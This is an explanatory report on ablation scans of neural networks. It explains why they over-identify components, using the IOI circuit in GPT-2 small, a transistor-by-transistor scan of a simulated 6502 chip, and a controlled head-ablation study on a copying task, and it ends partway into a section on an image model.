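# Ablation scans of neural networks and why they tend to flag too many components

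## What an ablation scan measures and how its hits are judged

An ablation scan finds which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. An experimenter disables the parts one at a time, runs the network on the same inputs each time, and ranks the parts by how much the behaviour degrades. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internal computations to try to recover the algorithm it runs. A component is any part that the experimenter can disable separately. The experimenter ablates a component by replacing its output, while the network runs, with a value that carries no information about the current input.

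A component can rank high without producing the behaviour, so it is risky to read the top of the ranking as a list of the components that do, as researchers often do. For example, a scan of a radio would rank the power cord alongside the tuner, because pulling the cord silences the radio even though the cord does not select the station.

The method comes from lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers damage a small region of nervous tissue and observe what the animal can no longer do. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explicitly borrowed the approach. It cites, among other precedents, an experiment that damaged the cochlea in newborn cats to study how early the two ears work together.

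Their first test network had 30 hidden units and recognized handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy. Removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and left the network almost unable to recognize 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1, and removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. A scan that tested only recognition of 1s would flag both unit 12 and unit 19, though only unit 19 mainly affects that digit.

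### The components of a transformer

Most of the scans in this report run on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token as a shared channel called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

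Each layer adds to the stream through its attention heads and then its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one position and writing to it at another. The MLP block works on each position separately, using many small units called neurons. An experimenter can ablate a whole block, a head or a single neuron. Scans of smaller units take longer because there are more units to test. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

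The addition is what makes heads easy to remove. If x is the stream entering an attention layer and h₁, h₂ and so on are its heads, the stream leaving that layer is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

and ablating a head changes one term of the sum. In code, the experimenter multiplies each head's output by a gate that is normally 1 and sets one gate to 0. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such gates and points out a consequence that is easy to overlook. The gate acts before the output reaches the residual stream, so every later layer loses that output too. The measured damage therefore includes whatever goes wrong downstream, as well as the head's direct effect on the answer.

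### The scan, step by step

The standard behaviour to test in a scan has become indirect object identification (IOI), named after the grammatical role of the missing name. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a competent language model continues with "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a model can solve it with a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. (In their example John does the giving, so the answer is "Mary".) They studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) still includes their templates in its test data.

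Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour with the logit difference. A logit is the score a language model gives each candidate token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

The scan then runs as follows.

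1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that bring it out, a metric, and the kind of component to test.
2. Run the intact network on all the inputs and record the baseline.
3. Ablate one component, leaving all the others intact.
4. Run the same inputs again and record the change in the metric. This change is the component's importance score.
5. Restore the component.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other component.
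7. Rank the components by importance score.
8. Set a threshold and flag every component above it.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write a component's importance score as Δ = P(network without the component) − P(network), where P is a loss, so a larger Δ means that removing the component does more damage.

A scan requires one evaluation per component plus a baseline, each covering the whole set of prompts. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is 145 evaluations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, consider this prohibitive for models with thousands of heads. Testing combinations would take far more evaluations, since the 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Scans therefore remove components one at a time, which reveals little about how they substitute for one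 another.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran an early scan of this kind on an English-to-French translation model. They zeroed each of the 96 attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and tested whether translation quality changed by a statistically significant amount. It did for only 8 heads, and in four of those cases the translations improved, so a scan can produce a short list of hits. The paper describes the other 88 heads as redundant "given the rest of the model", which is a weaker claim than saying they do nothing.

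The choice of metric, like the choice of threshold, affects how many components a scan flags. Suppose one head helps GPT-2 small recognise that a name should come next, whichever name it is. Ablating it lowers the probability of "John", so a scan that uses this probability flags the head. The logit difference between "John" and "Mary" barely changes, because both logits fall by about the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for exploratory work partly for this reason. They also warn against using accuracy, because several components may contribute to a right answer, and accuracy can attribute it entirely to whichever one happens to make that answer the top prediction.

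Researchers set thresholds mostly by judgement. Some take a fixed number of top components, and others use a significance test. A more careful scan also includes ablations of random components as a matched control, to see how much damage any removal does.

### What goes in the component's place

A network cannot run with a hole in it. Something has to stand where the component's output was, and the experimenter has several options.

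| Method | Replacement for the component's output | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Nothing the component wrote |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over a set of inputs | Whatever is constant across that set |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another, randomly drawn input | A realistic output, but one that belongs to a different input |
| Activation patching | Its output on a chosen contrasting input | Everything the two inputs have in common |

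Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary. Later components may have come to rely on a head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. They replaced outputs with averages instead. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts still encodes that a name occurs twice, which is half the solution. They therefore averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Any replacement can also harm performance by feeding the rest of the network false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

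Activation patching measures a narrower effect than the three ablations do. The experimenter runs the network on a contrasting prompt and saves the component's output, then runs the original prompt with the saved output in place of the component's own. For IOI, the contrasting prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to". The two prompts have the same grammar and introduce the same names in the same order, and differ only in who gives the apple. A head that registers "a name comes next" should produce much the same output on both, so patching it should have little effect, even though zeroing it could do real damage to the network's performance.

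Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation can hurt the answer by destroying any of this information, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. The simplest explanation for why an ablation scan flags so many components seems to be that it removes everything a component contributes, including contributions that many other tasks also need.

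Researchers don't agree on the terminology. Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as another name for patching from a chosen prompt, while Li and Janson reserve it for patching from a randomly drawn prompt. The narrower usage is more helpful because the two experiments test different things.

The result also depends on which run's outputs are replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts outputs from the contrasting run into the original run to show what breaks the behaviour, from denoising, which puts outputs from the original run into the contrasting run to show what restores it. In their example, two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either one is enough, noising only one changes nothing because the other is still there.

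An ablation scan tests whether removing a component breaks a behavior, so it should find every link in a chain where all the links are necessary, including links that merely have to be present. When two components are redundant, it tends to miss both. It can also underrate a component when others compensate for its loss, which is known as self-repair.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Researchers judge a scan's hits against a reference set, the components they take to be the right answer. In language-model research, the reference set usually comes from a circuit, a small set of components, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out the behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups and ran separate experiments on what the groups do.

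Three proportions describe the scan. Precision is the share of flagged components that belong to the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the scan flags. The false-positive rate, which is useful for the arithmetic, is the share of components outside the reference set that the scan flags.

In an invented example, a model has 144 heads, of which 20 are in the reference set. A scan flags 60 heads, including 18 of the 20 in the reference set. Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is 18 out of 60, or 30%. The false-positive rate is 42 out of 124, or about 34%. This is over-identification, because the scan found nearly every head it should have, but more than two thirds of the heads it flagged are wrong.

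Moving the threshold changes all three figures. The other rows below are invented as well.

| Heads flagged | Of these, in the reference set | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 35% | 88% | 1% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| 60 | 18 | 90% | 30% | 34% |
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| 144 | 20 | 100% | 14% | 100% |

A strict threshold gives a short, mostly correct list that misses many relevant heads, while a loose one finds those heads but also flags many irrelevant ones. The right threshold depends on how the list will be used. A researcher who plans to test every candidate afterwards may be happy with 60 heads, but one who plans to publish the list as an explanation should not be. The last row shows the score for flagging every head. Random picks would average the same 14% precision, so 30% is about twice as good as guessing.

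The floor points to a more general relation. Suppose the network has N components and a share p of them is in the reference set. With recall r, the scan flags r × p × N components correctly. The other (1 − p) × N components lie outside the reference set, and with a false-positive rate f the scan wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N of them. Dividing the correct hits by all hits, N cancels out:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

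For the invented scan, p is 20/144, or about 0.139, and the formula again gives a precision of 30%. With r still at 90% and f at 34%, precision would be 73% if half of all components belonged to the reference set, but 3% if only 1.1% did. The scan discriminates equally well in both cases, but in the second, components outside the reference set outnumber those in it by about ninety to one, so even a modest error rate produces far more false hits than correct ones. Doctors meet the same effect when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

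The 1.1% comes from Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but when each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit takes up 1.1% of the model. At that base rate, with recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1% for half the hits to be right. Finer units generally make the problem harder. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) examines the connections between components, and counts about 32,000 of them in GPT-2 small. For a task in which the model completes a year with a later one, the paper's search procedure kept 68 connections, all of which earlier manual work had already found. The procedure prunes connections cumulatively instead of testing them one at a time, as a scan does. Still, the result shows that although a tiny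 p makes low precision likely, precision can be high if the false-positive rate is tiny too.

Running an ablation scan on more prompts would average away false hits caused by random noise, but many false hits are probably systematic. A supporting component is necessary for a behaviour but does not perform the computation that distinguishes that behaviour from others. Removing it damages the behaviour every time, so a larger sample only measures the damage more precisely.

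### Three things "important" can mean

Much of the disagreement over scans comes from the word "important." An ablation scan measures only whether the output gets worse without a component, which is one sense of the word. A component can also be important because it carries information about the task, such as which name occurs twice, or because it performs a step that someone can identify and check.

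Researchers need other tests to determine whether a component carries information. One is probing, in which they train a small classifier on the component's activations and check whether it can predict the property in question. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), the probe does not interact with the network, so it can detect information that the network never uses. Activation patching partly addresses this limitation by showing whether the difference between two inputs affects the output through the component.

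Showing that a component performs an identifiable step requires another kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues labeled three heads "name mover heads" that seemed to copy the correct name into the answer. They checked that these heads attend to that name, and then that they copy whatever name they attend to, which a drop in the logit difference could not have shown. In the copying test, the input name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

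A head can also look purposeful without mattering to the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer built for tables of data and found two heads in its first layer whose attention was about equally concentrated on a few items. Ablating one had a large effect, but ablating the other had almost none. Conversely, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that changing a network's response by intervening on a component is not enough to establish that the component is meaningful.

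A scan ranks components by the damage their removal causes, while the reference set used to calculate its precision usually lists components with an identified role. Some of the scan's "errors" come from this mismatch. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains only attention heads, because they left the MLP blocks for later work. In early trials they did remove the blocks one at a time, and the model still did well on IOI except when they removed the first. A scan that included MLP blocks would very likely flag that first block, which would count as a false hit if the 26 heads were the reference set. The model does need the block, but neither the scan nor the reference set shows what it contributes, if anything, to choosing between "Mary" and "John".

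## Disabling every transistor of a simulated microprocessor

Researchers rarely know what each component of a neural network does, which makes it hard to tell a scan's correct hits from its false ones. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by scanning a simulated 1970s computer chip, which engineers already understand completely. They disabled its transistors (tiny electrical switches) one at a time and recorded which video games would still start. Although the chip is not a neural network and Jonas and Kording were concerned with the methods of neuroscience, their experiment tests the inference that readers of an ablation scan make, that a part is for a behaviour if damaging it stops that behaviour.

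### The chip and its three behaviours

The chip was the MOS 6502. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's home game console used it or a close variant, the 6507. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out from the photographs how the 3,510 switching transistors connect. The resulting simulator is accurate enough to run the original games.

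Jonas and Kording treated three of those games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so each game started up and ran by itself.

Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left the switch permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system then failed to draw the game's first frame.

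| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has. The difference is too small to matter here.)

If Jonas and Kording had tested only one game, their scan would have flagged the 1,560 transistors that stop all three games, plus any others that stop that one. The average over the three games is (3 × 1,560 + 2 × 200 + 186) / 3, or about 1,755 transistors, which is half the chip. About 89% of those transistors would also stop the other two games, but a researcher who tested only one game would have no way of knowing that.

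Disabling any one of the 186 transistors stops only a single game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" as evidence for "a Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game.

### What a one-game transistor does

Jonas and Kording do not trace the 186 transistors to particular circuits, but a fault in an adder could plausibly stop one game without affecting the others.

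The 6502 adds eight-digit binary numbers column by column, much as people add on paper. In each column, a small circuit called a full adder takes one digit from each number and any carry from the column on its right. It outputs a digit of the sum and a carry for the column on its left. The leftmost column stands for 128. If a stuck transistor holds the carry into that column at 0, the chip still adds 64 and 32 correctly and gets 96, but when it adds 64 and 64 it gets 0.

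Suppose Donkey Kong's start-up code does a sum of the second kind to work out where some data sits in memory, and the other two games never need that carry while starting. With the transistor disabled, Donkey Kong reads the wrong location and freezes before its first frame, while Space Invaders and Pitfall start normally. The scan has found a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong, but the transistor just helps pass a carry from one column to the next in any program that adds. If the programmers had put the data elsewhere in memory, Donkey Kong might have started too.

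The circuit that decodes instructions could produce the same pattern. In the 6507 it has 130 lines, each responding to certain instructions. One line in NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6507 Decode ROM* is labelled STY, after the instruction that copies the contents of register Y into memory. Any transistor on the line turns it off by switching on, so a transistor that is stuck on keeps the line off permanently. This would cause problems only for games that use STY while starting up. An engineer would describe the transistor as part of the circuit that recognises STY, without needing to mention any game.

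The program on the cartridge determines whether the screen shows Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Swapping cartridges changes the game and leaves every transistor as it was. Jonas and Kording scanned only the transistors, so the program was never among the candidates.

The scan's precision depends on the reference set used to score it, even when the list of hits is the same. If the reference set is "transistors specific to Donkey Kong", it is empty, so precision is zero whatever the scan flags. If it is "transistors that stop Donkey Kong from starting when stuck on", every hit is correct by definition.

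The paper's wording also moved in this direction. In the preprint of the same title, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude that the one-game transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version says "uniquely necessary", which is better, but "uniquely" still rests on a comparison of only three games. Disabling some of the 186 would probably have broken a fourth game as well. Researchers face the same problem when they compare damage across tasks in language models.

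Even "necessary" slightly overstates the result, because forcing a transistor on is different from removing it. Some transistors may stay off the whole time a game is starting. The game would start without them, but forcing one on could hold a wire at the wrong voltage and crash everything. Some of the 1,560 may therefore be unnecessary for starting any of the games. The scan probably also misses some transistors that the games use. A transistor that Donkey Kong uses only after the first frame counts as having no effect, so the 1,565 "harmless" transistors are not necessarily idle.

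### The but-for test

An ablation scan tests whether a behaviour would have occurred without a given component. This is the but-for test, which courts often use to decide whether someone caused a harm that might have happened regardless of what that person did.

The test flags everything that a computation depends on. The 6502 works in step with a clock signal, so a fault that blocks the clock stops Donkey Kong and every other program for the chip. The test would also flag the power supply, if it were among the parts disabled, and any arithmetic circuit that the game uses. This dependence is the most basic source of over-identification, because it produces false hits even when the experimenter makes no mistakes.

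The test cannot separate supporting components from components that perform the distinguishing step. To do that, an experimenter needs a second behaviour to compare with the first. A supporting component does the same job in both, while a component that performs the distinguishing step does something different in each. If the experimenter runs the first behaviour but gives that component its output from the second, the result shifts towards the second behaviour. Activation patching is a test of this kind, and swapping the cartridge is roughly the equivalent for the chip.

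Whether a component makes a distinction or only supports it depends on which outputs are compared. A component that detects that a name comes next only supports the choice of "John" over "Mary", but it may make the distinction when the question is why the model outputs a name rather than a place.

Philosophers illustrate the problem with a barn that burns down after someone drops a lit match in it. The fire would not have happened without the match, nor would it have happened without oxygen, so both pass the but-for test. An investigator names the match as the cause because oxygen was also in the barn the day before and is present in barns that never burn.

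Sometimes, though, "oxygen" is the correct answer. A firefighter trying to smother a fire needs to know that it depends on oxygen. If a factory keeps a tank full of nitrogen because the machinery inside throws off sparks, and a fire starts after air leaks in, an investigator will name oxygen as the cause because the machinery sparked every day without oxygen present.

The same goes for the clock and the adder. An engineer building a cheaper chip that only plays Donkey Kong needs a list of everything the game depends on, including the clock. Someone pruning a neural network to make it smaller needs the same kind of list. The clock is a false hit only for someone who wants to know what distinguishes Donkey Kong from other games, which is closer to what researchers usually want when they look for the circuit behind a behaviour.

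Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) discuss the microprocessor study in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* and complain that neuroscientists too often treat causal efficacy as understanding. In their example, a child can't play chess because the pieces are too heavy for her to lift. Lighter pieces let her play, but nobody learns anything about chess from the change.

Jonas and Kording argue that disabling transistors could have given more meaningful results if the processor had done the same mathematical operation at every step. That seems right, but it would only partly solve the problem, because a chip that only adds still needs its clock, and the scan would still flag it. Comparing a program that only adds with one that only copies data would help more, since a clock fault stops both, while many faults in the adder would spoil only the sums.

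Researchers can also measure the damage closer to where it starts. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same simulator to record how disturbing one transistor affected the others. They looked only at the first half-cycle of the clock after each disturbance, because the effects later spread to indirect targets and can even return to the transistor that started them. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, they found around 300 cause-and-effect pairs among some 36,000 pairs of transistors, or under 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the counts of failed games, but they suggest that a typical transistor directly affects very few others, and that so many transistors can stop a game largely because a local fault has plenty of time to spread.

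### How far the result carries over to trained networks

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told the magazine that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". He said that brains have backup circuits that take over when others fail, while the 6502 has far less redundancy. The chip also separates software from hardware, but in the brain "the software is the hardware".

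The point about redundancy is true, and Jonas and Kording largely concede it. Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, call redundancy a ubiquitous property of the nervous system. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* gives the example of the network that generates the breathing rhythm in mammals, whose output stays the same until a critical number of neurons is lost. Trained networks often tolerate damage too. In the translation model that Michel, Levy and Neubig tested, most heads could be removed individually without a measurable effect, whereas 55% of the chip's transistors stopped at least one game when disabled individually. The 6502 result is therefore no reason to expect half the components of a language model to be indispensable.

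But redundancy does not make the inference valid. A scan misses any component that has a full backup, whether that component only supports the behaviour or performs the distinguishing step. The scan still does not show which of the components it flags only support the behaviour.

The chip either drew a frame or it didn't, so the 1,560 transistors that stopped it when disabled can't be ranked by damage. A neural network's performance usually declines by degrees, so a researcher can rank its components. But the ranking can still put the equivalent of the chip's clock at the top, because the parts that everything depends on often do the most damage when they fail.

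Sejnowski's remark about software is the more serious objection. No transistor on the chip could have been specific to one behaviour. A trained network, however, stores much of what it has learned in the same weights that an experimenter disables, so some of its components may well be specific to a behaviour, and a scan could flag them correctly. The microprocessor result shows that a scan can return a list of apparently specialised parts when there are none, but it doesn't establish what share of a network's hits will be false.

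Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up on the study with a system that addresses most of these objections. They evolved a small neural network to play Space Invaders and measured damage by its score, which let them detect partial failure. The network was a mediocre player, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, but its score could still drop enough to show damage.

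Silencing the network's neurons one at a time mostly had very little effect, but silencing either of two input neurons lowered the score sharply. Each input neuron carries part of the compressed picture of the game, so this shows that the network plays worse when its input is degraded. It doesn't show which part of the network selects the moves. Silencing two other neurons improved the score.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then cut connections one at a time. The most damaging cut was to a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet silencing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect. A likely explanation is that neuron 0 sends the wrong signals without its loop, and these disrupt the rest of the network more than no signals would. When Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled many combinations of neurons and averaged the difference that each neuron made, neuron 0 ranked as the most important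 in the network.

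## Removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a copying task

Nobody has a wiring diagram of GPT-2 small like the one Jonas and Kording had for the 6502, but researchers know a good deal about how the model continues repeated text, so they can check a scan of that behaviour against earlier work. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports such a scan, with stricter controls than most. The scan identified five heads whose removal reliably harms copying, but none of them appears on published lists of the model's copying heads.

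### The prompts and the score

Each prompt gives four common English words and a full stop, then repeats the first three words. For example, "river chair green money. river chair green" should continue with "money". Huang drew the words at random, so grammar and general knowledge help little and the model has to copy the answer from earlier in the prompt. The intact model's top prediction was correct on 99.5% of 200 prompts.

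Huang used half the prompts to choose heads and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. The largest of 144 noisy measurements are partly the largest by luck, and measuring the chosen heads again on fresh prompts removes that bias.

A head's importance score is the drop in the correct word's mean log-probability, measured in nats (natural-log units), when the head's output is set to zero. In the intact model, the mean log-probability was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.1 nats multiplies a probability by about 0.90, and a drop of 1 nat multiplies it by about 0.37.

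Huang selected the five heads with the largest drops on the first half of the prompts and compared them with two matched controls, each made of 1,000 random draws. The random-head control takes any five of the 144 heads. The layer-matched control takes heads from the same layers as the selected five but excludes those five, in case removing almost any head from those layers does a lot of damage. Neither control needed further runs of the model, because the scan had already measured every head.

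### Five heads that copying depends on

Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so L0H7 is the eighth head in the first layer. Huang's top five were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. Four are in the first two layers and one is in the last.

The ranking of heads hardly changed between the two halves of the prompts. Spearman's rank correlation over all 144 heads was 0.974, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Removing the selected heads also did far more damage on the held-out prompts than removing the controls.

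| Heads removed, one at a time | Mean drop (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Five layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

A drop of 0.412 nats would lower a probability of 44% to about 29%. None of the 1,000 draws in either control did as much damage, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

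Huang tested whether the damage was specific to copying by removing the same heads on sums such as "Q: 7+12=". This raised the loss on arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, roughly two thirds of the increase on copying, which was 0.139 nats larger. About 8% of the random sets hurt copying more than arithmetic by at least that margin (p = 0.078), so the evidence for specificity is weak.

Huang had committed to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, whatever the outcome. In that run, the selected heads again easily beat both controls, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

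The result was different on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads. The top five heads were L0H1, L0H7, L0H9, L3H2 and L5H0, and removing one did an average of 0.586 nats of damage, compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. The damage was 0.492 nats greater on copying than on arithmetic, while the difference for random sets averaged only 0.023 (p = 0.001). The top heads therefore passed the specificity test on DistilGPT2 but failed it on GPT-2 small under the same procedure, so it would be unwise to assume either result for a third model.

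### Comparing the five with known copying heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. In a sequence of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. In the example prompt, an induction head at the second "green" would attend to "money", which followed the first "green", and make "money" more likely. Tom Lieberum applied this definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), and found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards.

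*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a manual inspection of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's output into simpler patterns called features, and looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head. They identified five induction heads, one of them "non-standard", and two previous-token heads. Previous-token heads record at each position what the preceding token was, and induction heads use that record to find their match. Wang and colleagues had earlier found two clear induction heads and two fuzzier ones while studying IOI.

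| Published list for GPT-2 small | Heads | In the top five of Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | None |
| Induction heads, Wang and colleagues | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | None |
| Previous-token heads, Wang and colleagues | L2H2, L4H11 | None |
| Duplicate-token heads, Wang and colleagues | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | L0H10 |

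None of the top five heads is on either list of induction heads, so precision and recall are both 0%. This is a different failure from over-identification. Five heads is a very strict threshold, and a longer shortlist might well include some induction heads. Five heads picked at random would also miss all five on the first list about 84% of the time, so the lack of overlap doesn't make the scan worse than guessing. But beating the controls so decisively didn't guarantee finding even one induction head.

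L0H10 is the only head with a published role that might help with copying. It has been described as a duplicate-token head, which detects repeats by attending from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. But Wang and colleagues saw L0H10 do this mainly with names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which are closer to Huang's prompts, L0H1 and L3H0 showed the behaviour clearly and L0H10 did not.

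The published lists could be incomplete. Ten features may not capture everything a head does, and the inspection deliberately looked at features that depend mostly on one head, so it would miss anything several heads do together. But there is independent evidence that the listed heads matter. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) used the model's weights to sort its heads into groups that seem to communicate closely. Removing one group, which contained five induction heads and some others, destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying. Removing a single induction head may do much less damage because the others are still there.

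### Why a stable ranking can name the wrong heads

The correlation of 0.974 shows that the ranking is not mostly noise, but a supporting component would also rank high in both halves. The controls show that removing any of the five heads does more damage than removing most others, including others in the same layer. A supporting component could pass that check too, just as pulling a radio's power cord does far more harm than cutting a random wire.

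The four early heads may be supporting components. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, heads in the first few layers mostly carry information about single tokens and pairs of tokens, and every later layer can use their output. An induction head has to match "green" to its earlier occurrence. If an early head helps to represent the word "green", removing it could spoil that match even though the head doesn't help select what to copy. Removing it could also spoil the representation of numbers in a sum, which would fit the damage to arithmetic.

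This explanation doesn't work for L11H0, because no attention layer comes after it. It can affect the prediction only directly or through the last MLP block. Perhaps it adjusts predictions in general, but Huang didn't test what any of the five heads compute.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang started from an existing program that turned out not to ablate heads at all. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per token. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. If z₁ to z₁₂ are the heads' outputs and W₁ to W₁₂ are the matching parts of the matrix, the layer adds

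W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

which is also 768 numbers long. To ablate the third head, an experimenter should set z₃ to zero before the multiplication, which removes one term from the sum. The program waited until the model had computed the whole sum and then zeroed 64 of its 768 entries. That left most of the third head's contribution in place and deleted a slice of what every other head had written.

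The mistake is easy to make because the attention module in the standard software returns only the finished sum, and 768 divides evenly into 12 slices of 64, so the program runs without an error and produces a ranking. Huang ran the scan both ways. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, where 0 would mean no linear relationship, and their top fives had no heads in common. On DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no shared heads. A researcher using the faulty version would have followed up on five essentially arbitrary slices of the residual stream.

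Huang guards against this with automatic tests on a small model. They check that an ablation changes only the intended head's numbers and that undoing it restores the original output exactly. These tests take little compute, and it seems sensible to run them before any scan.

### When accuracy hides the damage

GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and a scan scored by accuracy would have flagged no heads as important for arithmetic. The correct answers had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.06%, which ablation could still lower.

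The model's accuracy on the copying task was close to its ceiling. In that range, accuracy can reflect a large loss but may miss a moderate one. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 44% and its closest rival has 10%. If removing a head lowers the correct word's probability to 29%, it will probably still be the top prediction, and accuracy won't change. Huang therefore used log-probability to choose and test heads.

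The floor also weakens arithmetic as a control task. The model couldn't do the sums, so an ablation had no working ability to damage. The drop of about 0.273 nats may just mean that the model became less inclined to answer with a number. A task that GPT-2 small does well without copying would be a fairer comparison.

### From correlation to mechanism

Huang lists the claims a researcher might make about a component in order of strength. The middle column below shows the kind of evidence each claim would need.

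| Claim | Evidence | The five heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's activity varies with the behaviour | Not tested |
| Decodability | A probe can read task information from the head's output | Not tested |
| Intervention effect | Removing the head changes the behaviour | Supported on held-out prompts, against both controls |
| Specific causal contribution | Removal harms this behaviour more than others | Not supported |
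| Mechanistic role | Experiments identify the step that the head performs | Not tested |

Judging by the table, a researcher doesn't have to establish the weaker claims first. Ablation can show that a head matters even if nobody has tried to decode its output. But ablation alone cannot establish the claim in the last row, however many prompts the researcher uses. To investigate a head's role, Huang suggests activation patching and tests of how the head's effect depends on the input. The fourth claim has some support for the heads in DistilGPT2, but only in comparison with arithmetic.

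The study has other limits. Both models belong to the GPT-2 family, and Huang tried only one division of the prompts into halves. All the ablations were zero ablations, so spoofing may have caused part of the damage.

### Shuffled perturbations in an image model

Comparing heads with other heads also doesn't show whether the damage comes from losing what a head computed or from making a large change at a sensitive point in the network. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) separated these explanations in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks scan an image's patches in sequence while updating a running memory.

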